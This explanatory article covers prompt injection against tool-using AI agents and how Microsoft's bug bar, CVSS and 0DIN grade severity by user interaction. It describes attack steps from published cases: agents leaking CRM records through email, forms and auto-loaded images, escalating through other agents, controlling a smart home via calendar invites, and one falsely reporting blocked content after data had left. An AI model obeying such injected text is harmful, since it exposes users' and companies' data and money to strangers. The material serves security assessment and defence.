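# Prompt injection that acts with another user's authority, and how user interaction changes its severity

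## What prompt injection is and what a severity rating measures

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from someone entitled to give one. Microsoft publishes the criteria its security team uses to rate such attacks. When an attacker exfiltrates another user's data (sends it somewhere the attacker can read it) or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf (things the attacker could not do alone), the rating depends on whether the attack needs user interaction. Microsoft rates the attack Critical if it requires "no user interaction (e.g., zero click)" and Important, one level lower, if it requires "some user interaction (e.g., one or more clicks)".

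Both cases cause the same loss, but they differ in what the victim had to do first. Whether this should change the rating depends on how these attacks work and what a rating is for.

### How an agent comes to obey a stranger

AI agents are the systems most exposed to prompt injection. They are language models connected to tools, so they can read data and take actions for a user. Suppose a user asks an agent with access to their email to summarise this month's invoices. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, which runs roughly as follows.

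1. The user types the request. The program that runs the model, called the host, adds it to the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of the tools available.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request to search the inbox. The host carries it out with the user's credentials and gets back the matching messages, including any that strangers sent.
3. The host puts those messages into the same running text that already holds the developer's instructions and the user's request.
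4. The model continues from that text. It may write the summary, or it may produce another tool call, for instance to forward a message. The host carries that out too, with the same credentials.

An attacker can act with a user's authority without stealing the user's password. If a stranger's message contains what looks like a request to forward invoices to another address, the model may call the mail service to forward them. The call carries a valid credential, so the mail service can't distinguish it from one the user requested.

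Prompt injection becomes possible when the host puts trusted and untrusted material into one text. Researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities point out in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that a model processes both as a single stream of tokens (word fragments), with no separation by source. David C goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writing that a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions at all and only predicts the next token.

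That title compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, many of which take commands in a language called SQL. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and a carelessly written site runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database engine can never interpret that text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for keeping instructions apart from other text.

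Developers try to mark the difference by labeling each piece of text, for example as "user" or "tool output", and they train models to give some labels more authority than others. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), these labels are useful engineering practice but don't create a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal activity of several models to find out why. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which label a passage carried. Because only the label varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of labels. They then tested it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b,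 an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With no labels, the average was 83%. When they relabelled the whole conversation as user text, the average was 85% again, and the classifier gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text.

So the model was responding to how a passage sounded, and the label hardly mattered. The gardening figures come from one fairly small model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to exfiltrate data. The attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model did what the injected text asked) rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Their account also gives a reason to be wary of good scores on familiar test attacks, because a model can refuse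 a request after seeing similar ones in training, without reliably identifying where the request came from.

It is debatable how far better training will fix this. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu report that most of the attacks they know of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and they expect a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. They are less hopeful about filters that screen incoming text, because the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, and detecting those is the same problem as detecting lies, often without the necessary context. Fortune (2025) quoted another OpenAI post that described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the stronger conjecture that persistent attackers will always get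 past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

These positions are more similar than they appear, since none of them guarantees that a model will refuse every injected instruction. For severity ratings, a model's tendency to refuse makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not reliably block it.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the agent's own interface, for example to get a shop's chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. The attacker is also the user, so there may be no victim whose access the attacker could use. Microsoft does not count extracting a service's system prompt as a vulnerability.

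In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in content that the agent later reads. David C's example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. A candidate hides text in their CV that instructs the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

Definitions of prompt injection vary a little. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model. That definition includes the CV but not the shop's chatbot.

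*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which Microsoft's criteria cite, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues studied attacks by someone else and demonstrated them on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built. These qualitative demonstrations showed that such attacks could work but did not measure how often they succeeded.

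The more lasting part of the paper is its taxonomy. Greshake and colleagues organised it by threat (data theft, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content, loss of service) rather than by technique, hoping it would survive changes in technique. They also distinguished ways of delivering the text. An attacker can leave it on a web page for a search to retrieve, email it to an assistant that processes incoming mail, or trick the user into pasting it in. Pasting requires much more of the victim than receiving an email does, and Microsoft's two sentences depend on this difference.

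Attacks of this kind now reach mainstream office software. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes ReLeak, a group of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft's AI assistant. Security researchers built the attacks, and Microsoft had already patched all three.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers named the underlying problem, the "confused deputy", decades before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. It involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't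 have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and Tymshare lost its billing information.

A confused deputy is a program that has been tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had "no way to keep them apart". He didn't want to patch the compiler to check for forbidden file names, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and some users had legitimate reasons to write in that directory. He preferred to give programs capabilities, each of which identifies a particular file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would then write its debugging output with a capability that the user supplied, and its statistics with a separate one of its own.

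The invoice agent is in the compiler's position. The stranger who sent the message cannot read the user's inbox or send mail from it, but the agent can do both, and the stranger uses that access by writing to the agent. Surapani and colleagues note some ways the agent's case is harder than the compiler's. A model's choice of action is probabilistic. The user's authority may pass through several programs before it reaches the mail service, and a limit such as "read only" can be lost in between. The attacker's request also arrives inside a document or an email, whereas the compiler received an explicit file name.

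David C concludes from this that designers should concentrate on limiting what a confused language model can do, because programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but a language model is "inherently confusable". The post cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have only a stranger's access, which would stop the invoice attack. The rule would also prevent a fair part of what people want an email agent to do, which is presumably why products keep shipping without this restriction.

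### What a severity rating is for

A company that receives a report of such an attack usually has other reports waiting, and it uses severity ratings to decide which problems to fix first. In its criteria for online services, Microsoft says it will "always prioritize fixing important and critical severity issues". If a company pays outside researchers for their findings, the rating often affects the payment. The rating also serves as a public warning. In its *Security Update Severity Rating System*, Microsoft advises customers to apply Critical updates immediately and Important ones at the earliest opportunity.

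A severity rating doesn't work if it depends on who files the report. Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, explained why Microsoft had abandoned an earlier scheme called DREAD, in which the person filing a bug scored it from 1 to 10 on five qualities and took the average. In Sullivan's example, a developer gives a database flaw 3.8 because the developer thinks the attack takes expert knowledge and a lot of time, while a tester gives the same flaw 10.0 because the tester knows of tools on the internet that automate the attack. If the developer had found the flaw first, the product might well have shipped with it.

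Microsoft addressed this with the bug bar, a published table that matches kinds of vulnerability to severity tiers, so that the person assessing a report can look up the rating. In *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, Microsoft tells development teams never to relax the bar once they have set it. The prompt-injection criteria are a bug bar too, but Microsoft calls them guidelines and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit, so the assessor still has to use some judgement.

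A severity rating describes the flaw, not the risk to a particular organisation. Microsoft's update ratings reflect the worst theoretical outcome if someone exploited the vulnerability. The company treats the likelihood of exploitation separately and urges customers to evaluate their own environments. For example, a Critical flaw in how an agent handles email poses little risk to a firm that never connected its agent to email, while a firm whose staff click without checking might reasonably worry more about an Important flaw.

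Microsoft's severity ratings don't depend only on the worst outcome, though. Its two sentences on prompt injection describe the same worst outcome but carry different ratings. User interaction seems to affect the rating as a rough proxy for how easily the attack succeeds.

Published findings often carry two further labels. One is a CVE, a public identifier and record for a single vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, partner organisations around the world assign and publish these records so security staff can be sure they are discussing the same issue. The identifier itself does not indicate how serious the flaw is.

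The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10 based on its properties. FIRST, a US non-profit, owns and manages it. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* separates the base score, which reflects qualities that stay constant over time and across users' environments, from adjustments for changing conditions or a particular user's setup.

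The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes base scores and leaves the adjustments to others. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". It also explains that when a vendor announces a vulnerability without giving any details, NVD assumes the worst and scores it 10.0, so a high score sometimes reflects only a lack of information. The names of the ratings can mislead too. Microsoft's tiers are Critical, Important, Moderate and Low, while the bands in current versions of CVSS are Critical (9.0 and above), High, Medium and Low. Because Microsoft looks its tier up in a table and CVSS users calculate theirs, a flaw can be Critical on one scale and not on the other.

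## Establish whose authority the attack used and what it did

Before counting how many clicks an attack needed from the user, anyone rating a prompt-injection report has to determine whether the attacker got anything they had no right to. That depends on who wrote the text the model followed, whose credentials the tool call carried, and who was harmed. In the invoice case, a stranger wrote the email, the tool call sent the user's credentials to the mail service, and the user lost the invoices, so the stranger used the user's authority.

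To keep these facts apart in a system with many parts, Surapani and colleagues draw two graphs of it. The first shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the user and the company that runs the agent down to the agent and its tools. The second shows where each piece of text came from and where it can go. An email inbox appears in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can leave text in it. They consider a tool call legitimate only if the first graph shows that someone with authority delegated the action and the second shows that the text that prompted it came from a source entitled to prompt it.

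A valid credential shows only that authority was delegated. For the same reason, a log of which account made each call won't resolve a report like this. In the invoice attack, it would show the user's own account forwarding the user's own mail.

### When only the attacker is affected

Microsoft's 2023 announcement *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which extended the company's bug bar to AI, puts a manipulated response out of scope if only the attacker sees it. Microsoft assigns higher severity when the response reaches other users or is used in a decision that affects them.

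The announcement says little about why this rule exists, but the reason is fairly clear. Someone who uses their own account to talk a chatbot into insulting them has gained no access beyond what the account already had, so no boundary between users has failed and a patch would protect nobody else. Microsoft still invites reports of such behaviour through the product's feedback channel, as it does for other non-security bugs. Microsoft also requires more than the ability to get text into a prompt. Injecting an instruction that makes the model do a completely different task qualifies, but injecting irrelevant information doesn't.

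This rule depends on who is harmed, so direct injection is still in scope if the attacker's own session can reach someone else's data or money.

### How an attacker borrows authority

Many assistants sign in as the person using them, and an attacker who controls such an assistant can reach exactly what that person can. Agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool that lets employees build agents without writing code, can work this way. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent's actions then run under the user's identity, and the agent can't do anything the user lacks permission to do. An attack can therefore do more damage when the victim is an administrator than when the victim is a trainee.

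Other agents have their own identity. According to BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio*, an agent built in Copilot Studio registers as an application with Microsoft's sign-in service and receives a service account, which it can use on behalf of a signed-in user or alone in the background. When it works alone, the attacker uses authority that the organisation gave to the software, not to a particular user. Microsoft's severity criteria are hard to apply here because they are worded as if the victim were a particular user. The assessor has to ask whose records the account could reach, because an account that can open every customer's file is more useful to an attacker than most employees' logins.

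#### Shared agents that run on their builder's login

The employee who builds an agent in Copilot Studio, known as its maker, can connect a tool using their own login. The agent then uses the maker's credentials no matter who is talking to it. In a February post on common configuration mistakes, Microsoft (2026) describes this as a path to privilege escalation, because every user inherits the maker's permissions. If the maker also turns off sign-in, anyone with the link is a user, so an outsider can type instructions into the agent.

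Sources disagree about how easily an agent ends up using its maker's credentials. Microsoft's post says that tools use the end user's credentials by default and that a maker who changes this sees a warning, but it also says that certain tools default to the maker's credentials. BeyondTrust reports that Copilot Studio often selects them. Microsoft's documentation shows that both kinds are available unless an administrator forbids the maker's. Administrators have a practical reason to allow the maker's credentials, because an agent that starts on a schedule or when a message arrives has no live user to sign in and fails without stored credentials.

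*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how the security company Zenity attacked an agent of this kind. Zenity built a simplified replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made in Copilot Studio, and that Microsoft had featured on its YouTube channel to show what the product could do. The replica watched a mailbox, looked up the customer and passed each request to the right representative. It acted on any email that arrived, without anyone at the target company having to do anything, so an outsider could instruct it by writing to it. It replied to one email with a file listing which employees handled which accounts, and to another with dozens of customer records from Salesforce, as many as would fit in the message.

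Sharbat doesn't specify whose login the Salesforce connection used. It was presumably the builder's, judging by Microsoft's documentation on agents that run without a live user. Either way, the outsider had no access of their own to the records. Microsoft rated the finding critical, with information disclosure as its impact, and issued a fix in April 2025, two months after the report. Zenity's testing suggested the fix was mainly a classifier that blocked the messages Zenity had used, and Sharbat expected other wordings to get through.

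Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an attacker who types directly into the agent. Tenable, another security company, built a travel-booking agent, gave it restrictive instructions and stocked it with invented customers and card numbers. Its researchers then posed as a customer, asked for a range of reservation numbers and received the card details attached to each one. They also changed the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, because the agent's permission to edit bookings covered the price field. The attacker used only their own session, but the finding is in scope because in a real deployment the attack would have exposed other customers' data and lost the travel company money.

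The leak of card details hardly needed prompt injection. Tenable describes the request for other people's bookings as a straightforward prompt with no tricks. The agent could fetch any reservation by its number, and nothing checked who was asking. A web form without that check would have leaked the same records. An assessor could reasonably treat this half of the finding as an access-control flaw. Microsoft said in its 2023 announcement that its older categories already cover many of the flaws that arise in AI systems.

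A public form can serve the same purpose as Zenity's mailbox. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes vulnerabilities that Capsule Security found in Copilot Studio and Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. In each product, an attacker could use a public form to exfiltrate company data. Both vendors issued patches.

#### Agents that call on other agents

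Companies use ServiceNow's software to track IT requests as tickets. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share a task. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. One read and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records.

Costello then created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and used that account to file a ticket containing instructions. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, that agent called on the second. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own, where the attacker could read them. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role and emailed records out of the company. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

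Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, unless someone configures them otherwise, so the attack used the administrator's credentials throughout. The second agent contributed tools rather than additional privileges, so it is slightly misleading to call it more privileged than the first. To judge how much harm such an attack could do, an assessor needs to know the tools of every agent within reach, including those that see the attacker's text only after another agent passes work to them.

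Surapani and colleagues write that in a well-formed system, authority can only shrink as one party delegates to another. In Costello's test, it didn't shrink. The job was to process one ticket, but the second agent could still use the administrator's access to open a different one.

ServiceNow told Costello that its agents were behaving as intended. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, the company updated its documentation and declined to change the product. Costello doesn't really dispute ServiceNow's description, and The Hacker News (2025) quotes him calling the behaviour "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". They disagree about who is responsible for a default. Publishing agents to the same channel puts them on one team and makes them discoverable, so a customer can have this setup without choosing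 it. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such problems and so has an interest in publicising them, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

### SalesBleed

Zenity published SalesBleed, a set of flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce, on 24 September 2026. Salesforce's main product is a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of a company's customers and deals. Its standard Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on the company's public website and saves each submission as a lead (a prospective customer). *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) and *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) describe the following attack.

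1. An outsider with no Salesforce account submitted the form, with instructions for an agent among the answers.
2. Salesforce stored the submission as an ordinary lead, where it could sit unnoticed.
3. An employee later asked Agentforce to process the lead. The agent followed the text in it and looked up other customer records.
4. The agent's reply included an image on the attacker's server. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and the request for it carried the data out.

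Two trust boundaries failed. The agent treated the contents of a record as instructions, and data then passed from the CRM to a server that the company had never approved. Salesforce had a control for the second boundary, Trusted URLs, which blocks links and images from unapproved domains. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* explains that Salesforce had enforced this control in response to ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack that stole CRM data through the same kind of form. Zenity found addresses that the control failed to block. Antipov adds that Agentforce could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content when the data had already left.

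The attacker could also extract data through Slack, the workplace chat service, because it automatically fetches a preview of any link in a message. Agentforce could reply in Slack threads without asking the employee first and without showing clearly who had prompted the message, so an outsider could also have the company's own agent post phishing messages to its staff.

Zenity's demonstration took company names, deal sizes and email addresses, but the same method would have worked on any data the agent's query tool could reach. The lead also stayed in the database, so each new request about it could trigger the instructions again. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, found no CVE for the flaws and no public evidence that anyone had exploited them.

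Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June. Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August, and Zenity confirmed the fix the next day. This fix dealt only with data theft, though Poireault treats it as the final one. Antipov and 三村 both say that by 21 September Zenity had confirmed the last fix, which requires the user to approve a Slack post before the agent sends it.

A stranger wrote the text, and the company, its staff and the customers in its records would have borne the harm. The published accounts differ on whose credentials the agent used. Antipov writes that the agent could reach records within the employee's rights. 三村 describes legitimate permissions granted to the agent itself, which in the researchers' environment covered customer accounts as well as leads. If the employee's rights set the limit, the loss depends on who opens the lead, but if the agent's permissions do, a junior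 employee's request could expose as much as a director's. The finding is in scope either way because the stranger had neither kind of access, but an assessor would need to know which limit applied to describe the worst case.

### Actions, data theft and altered output

A hijacked agent can do three kinds of harm. It can take an action, such as deleting a meeting or changing a record. It can exfiltrate data. It can also give the victim an altered answer, such as one containing a false claim or an advertisement, without changing anything else.

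Real attacks often combine actions with data theft. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes an attack that Zenity researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated in 2025 on Einstein, an earlier Salesforce assistant. An attacker planted records in the CRM and waited for a sales representative to ask a routine question about recent cases. Einstein then replaced every customer's email address with one at the attacker's domain. This was an action, since no data left the database at that moment, but later messages to customers would pass through the attacker's domain and give the attacker data as well. Salesforce fixed the flaw in July 2025.

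Theft can also depend on an action. Zenity's mailbox agent stole records by sending an email, which its builder had designed it to do. It seems best to classify such a finding by what the victim lost and to record the tool the agent used separately, since the vendor has to fix that tool.

The severity of altered output depends greatly on who relies on it, though it can look like the least serious of the three. In David C's example of the CV with hidden text, the recruiter's model gives a false assessment of a candidate, and someone else may lose the job as a result, even though the model takes no action and leaks nothing. Microsoft's 2023 criteria raise the severity of a manipulated response in this situation.

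### The Gemini calendar study

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) give the fullest published demonstration of actions triggered by prompt injection. They attacked Google's Gemini assistant on the web, in its mobile app and through Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker's text arrived in a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document. The attacker needed the victim's email address and an ordinary laptop to send it.

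Gemini uses a main model, the orchestrator, which plans each task and hands parts of it to specialised agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and the phone's own functions. Google had tried to isolate these agents by letting only the orchestrator start another agent and by keeping each agent's working text private. But every agent returned its output to the orchestrator, and the Calendar agent's output included meeting titles, so text from an invitation could reach the orchestrator and, through it, influence the other agents. A stranger who could only propose a meeting gained some control over the victim's house.

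The researchers deleted events from the calendar, opened the windows of a flat, turned on its boiler and lights, and started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. They also made the phone open a web page, which revealed the user's approximate location and began a file download. In one test of data theft they obtained the titles of six meetings, and in another they obtained the subject line of an email. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android.

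#### What the user had to do

The user had to ask Gemini about upcoming meetings or recent emails. In most of the attacks that controlled the home or opened an app, the user also had to make an ordinary reply, such as thanking the assistant. The user didn't open a link or approve anything. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to act, as in a one-click attack, but the attacker needn't persuade them to do anything unusual, since people check their meetings and email several times a day.

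The invitation also had to appear in the victim's calendar. Google lets users accept invitations from everyone or only from known senders. The stricter setting would stop many strangers but not a colleague, a former friend or a spouse, all of whom the study lists among the likely attackers.

#### How the study rated the threats

The researchers adapted a risk assessment from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored each attack's impact on the user's finances, daily operations, safety and privacy, and kept the worst of the four. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, covering equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and user interaction. An attack scored 3 for user interaction if it needed none, 2 if it needed the user to do something they do often, 1 if it needed an unusual action, and 0 if it needed extensive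 involvement.

Most of the attacks had the same likelihood:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

The study counts an average of 2.4 or higher as "very likely". A version of the attack that needed no action from the user would average 2.67 and stay in that band. A version that needed the user to make an unusual request would average 2.33, which counts only as "likely". So needing a routine question rather than no action doesn't change the likelihood band, but needing an unusual question can lower the final rating.

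Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk. Their written list has four critical risks, two very high, four high, three medium and one low, so ten of the fourteen, or 71%, are high or above. They probably got 73% (eleven out of fifteen) by counting the Zoom attack twice, because they carried it out both by invitation and by email.

What the percentage measures matters more than the small discrepancy. The likelihood score reflects how easily someone could mount the attack, and none of its six parts measures how often Gemini followed the injected instructions. The evidence for some of the fourteen threats is also less direct than for others. For disinformation, the researchers relied on someone else's earlier demonstration, and they describe the computer worm as something an attacker could build from their method of stealing email data. They also rated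 email theft as critical based on a test that obtained a subject line, which is reasonable as a worst-case estimate but goes beyond what they showed.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by adding more confirmation steps for sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly, and using classifiers to detect injected text. It called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a working product.

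The researchers also estimated the risk that would remain if Google adopted their proposed defences, which include tighter separation between agents and checks before one tool triggers another. The average likelihood score would fall to 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack stops being rated "unlikely", and no threat would be rated above medium. They based these estimates on their judgement of how much more skill, equipment and time an attacker would need, and did not test attacks on a protected version of Gemini.

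### Why one tier covers very different outcomes

The study's ratings vary a good deal within each kind of outcome. In the table below, the worm counts as data theft because it spreads by stealing contacts and emails. The Zoom attack counts as an action, although it also captures private video.

| Outcome | Lowest risk in the study by Nassi and colleagues | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Output altered | Disinformation: low | Phishing: very high |
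| Action taken | Deleting or adding a meeting, downloading a file: medium | Opening windows, streaming video: critical |
| Data taken | Approximate location: high | Emails, worm: critical |

Microsoft's current criteria put privileged actions and data theft in the same tier. The table gives some support for this, since both can be critical and a rule that always ranked one above the other would be hard to defend. Google and 0DIN, a programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI systems, do rank the two separately.

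A shared tier hides differences among actions. By Microsoft's wording, deleting a meeting and opening the windows in the victim's home get the same rating if both count as privileged actions and the victim did equally little in each case. Nassi and colleagues separate them by asking how easily the victim could undo the damage and what might follow from it. The victim can easily restore a meeting or close a window, but a burglar may already have come in through the window. The victim can't take back stolen data once the attacker has a copy.

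Assessors also have fewer precedents for attacks that take actions than the publicity might suggest, because many of the best-known zero-click cases involve only data theft. Zenity traces one recurring method to June 2023, when Johann Rehberger showed that an injected Bing assistant could leak data through the images it displayed. EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also stole data, as did ForcedLeak, which its discoverers scored 9.4 on CVSS, according to The Hacker News (2025). These attacks may have been limited to data theft partly because most early assistants could search and answer long before they could change a record or post a message. A year after ForcedLeak, SalesBleed began with the same public form, but by then the agent behind the form could also write to the company's staff.

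## Count what the victim has to do

After identifying whose authority an attack used, an assessor needs to establish how much that person had to do for it to work. It is safer to judge this from the events than from published labels, because researchers use "zero-click" both for attacks in which the victim did nothing and for attacks in which the victim typed a question.

1. List everything that happened, in order, from the attacker's delivery of the text to the harm.
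2. Mark each event that a person other than the attacker carried out.
3. For each marked event, ask whether that person would have done it anyway, even if the attacker had sent nothing.

The list begins at delivery, so it leaves out setting up the product. An employee may have connected an assistant to their mailbox months earlier, and the attack would fail without that connection, but that setup counts as configuration. Under the specification for FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) 4.0 (2023), assessors should assume that the system is already in whatever configuration the attack needs. Version 3.1 has the same rule.

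Actions the software takes belong on the list too, because they are easy to mistake for the user's. In SalesBleed, the image that carried the data out loaded automatically, so the only event to mark was the employee's request to process the lead.

The person who triggers an injection may not be the person the attacker contacted. Adversa AI's *Top 10 zero-click attacks against AI agents* describes GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise in which an attacker could plant instructions by sharing a document with someone at a company. Any employee who later asked an ordinary question, such as one about budgets, could bring that document into the model's context. CVSS counts action by any human other than the attacker, so an assessor would record the employee's question as user interaction. But requiring such a question gives little protection in a large company, where employees regularly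 ask about budgets.

The third step is to separate what users do anyway from what the attacker has to get them to do. Gemini's users ask about their meetings whether or not a stranger has sent them an invitation, but they can click a link in a stranger's email only if the stranger sends one. Someone whose job is to open links from customers may be very likely to click, but the attack still depends on a choice they make about something the attacker supplied.

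### The refund assistant

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A shop gives its customer-service staff an assistant that reads incoming mail and can approve refunds with an employee's authority. A stranger who has bought nothing sends an email containing instructions to pay them a refund, and the assistant follows them. The stranger couldn't approve a refund alone, so this is a privileged action. The shop loses the same money in each of these versions:

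- In version A, the assistant processes each email when it arrives and approves the refund. Nobody at the shop does anything.
- In version B, the assistant reads mail only on request. An employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages, and the assistant approves the refund while preparing it.
- In version C, the email contains a link that opens the assistant with the stranger's instructions already in it. The assistant approves the refund after the employee clicks the link.
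- In version D, the assistant reads the email on arrival and prepares the refund, then waits. It pays only after the employee presses Approve.

Version A is close to Zenity's replica of the customer-service agent, which acted on any email that reached its mailbox. In version B, the employee would have acted the same way without the stranger, but in C and D the employee responds to a link or an approval request that exists only because the stranger wrote.

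### How three schemes grade the versions

The user interaction metric in CVSS 3.1 records whether an attack can happen "solely at the will of the attacker" or whether another user, "or user-initiated process", must take part. Its value is None if an attacker can exploit the system "without interaction from any user", and Required if a user must first "take some action". FIRST's example of Required is a flaw that an attacker can exploit only while an administrator installs an application.

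CVSS 4.0 keeps None and splits Required into Passive and Active. FIRST uses Passive for "limited interaction" that it considers involuntary and that doesn't override any protection. One example is using a website that an attacker has altered to run malicious content when the page loads. Active covers "specific, conscious interactions" with the system and the attacker's material, as well as actions that defeat a protection. Examples include importing a file in a particular way and accepting a security warning.

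Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, a commentary on the preview of version 4.0, explains the split more plainly. An interaction is Passive if even a savvy user couldn't have spotted and avoided it. Training and warnings can reduce the risk from Active interactions. This distinction helps when a victim merely opens the attacker's email, which the third step of the procedure handles badly. The victim wouldn't have opened that email if it hadn't arrived, but even a careful person has to read their mail, so Passive seems the better grade.

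The third scheme comes from the reward programme 0DIN. Eddings (2026), in *0DIN Expands*, set out three grades in March 2026 for attacks on agents:

- Zero-click attacks need no interaction from the victim. The text takes effect when the agent processes it, and 0DIN rates this way of delivering an attack High.
- A passive trigger is a routine action by the victim, such as opening a file or visiting a page. 0DIN rates it Medium.
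- Active deception means that the attacker must convince the victim to take a specific action that looks legitimate. 0DIN rates it Low.

0DIN pays nothing for an attack in which the victim must paste the attacker's text into their own agent.

Applied to the refund assistant, the definitions give these grades:

| Version | What the employee does | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
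| A | Nothing | None | None | Zero-click |
| B | Asks for a summary | Required | Passive | Passive trigger |
| C | Clicks the stranger's link | Required | Active | Active deception |
| D | Presses Approve | Required | Active | Active deception |

In Version A, the assistant doesn't count as a "user-initiated process" just because an employee once switched it on. Under the configuration rule, the assessor assumes the assistant is already running.

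Version C closely resembles reflected cross-site scripting, which the CVSS 4.0 specification counts as Active. In that web attack, the victim's browser sends the attacker's text to a trusted site, usually because the victim followed a link.

Version D is Active because the employee accepts a prompt. It stays Active even if the employee approves forty refunds a day and barely reads them, although that habit affects how much protection the approval button gives. 0DIN has no separate grade for approvals. Active deception is the nearest fit because the prepared refund has to look legitimate.

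Version B is the hardest to classify. Under the wording of CVSS 3.1, its User Interaction value is Required, so asking for a summary counts the same as clicking a stranger's link. Microsoft's criteria also have two categories, and their examples don't cover a victim who interacts with the assistant but clicks nothing the attacker sent.

0DIN's examples leave it unclear how its scheme would grade version B. Eddings describes the most valuable kind of submission as a zero-click attack hidden in an issue (a bug report or request) on the code-hosting site GitHub, with "no user action beyond having the agent review the issue". Having an agent review an issue is much like having it summarise the mail, so version B might also be zero-click. But 0DIN's example of active deception is a request to review a proposed code change. The difference may be whether the attacker had to ask for the review, which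 would fit the third step of the procedure, but Eddings doesn't say so. A researcher with a version B finding would do well to describe the victim's exact action and let 0DIN choose the grade.

### Attacks with several steps

Real attacks often combine these versions. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, that a researcher reported in February 2024. A phishing email led Copilot to retrieve sensitive information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link. The data went to the attacker only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

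The security company Permiso describes a similar mixture of Passive and Active interaction. An employee presses Summarise on an email, as they might on any other, and the summary contains what looks like a Microsoft security notice with a link. Pressing Summarise is Passive, and clicking the link is Active. The whole attack should be graded Active, because the phishing fails unless the employee clicks. Still, the employee will probably trust the link more in a summary from a tool their employer provided than in a stranger's email.

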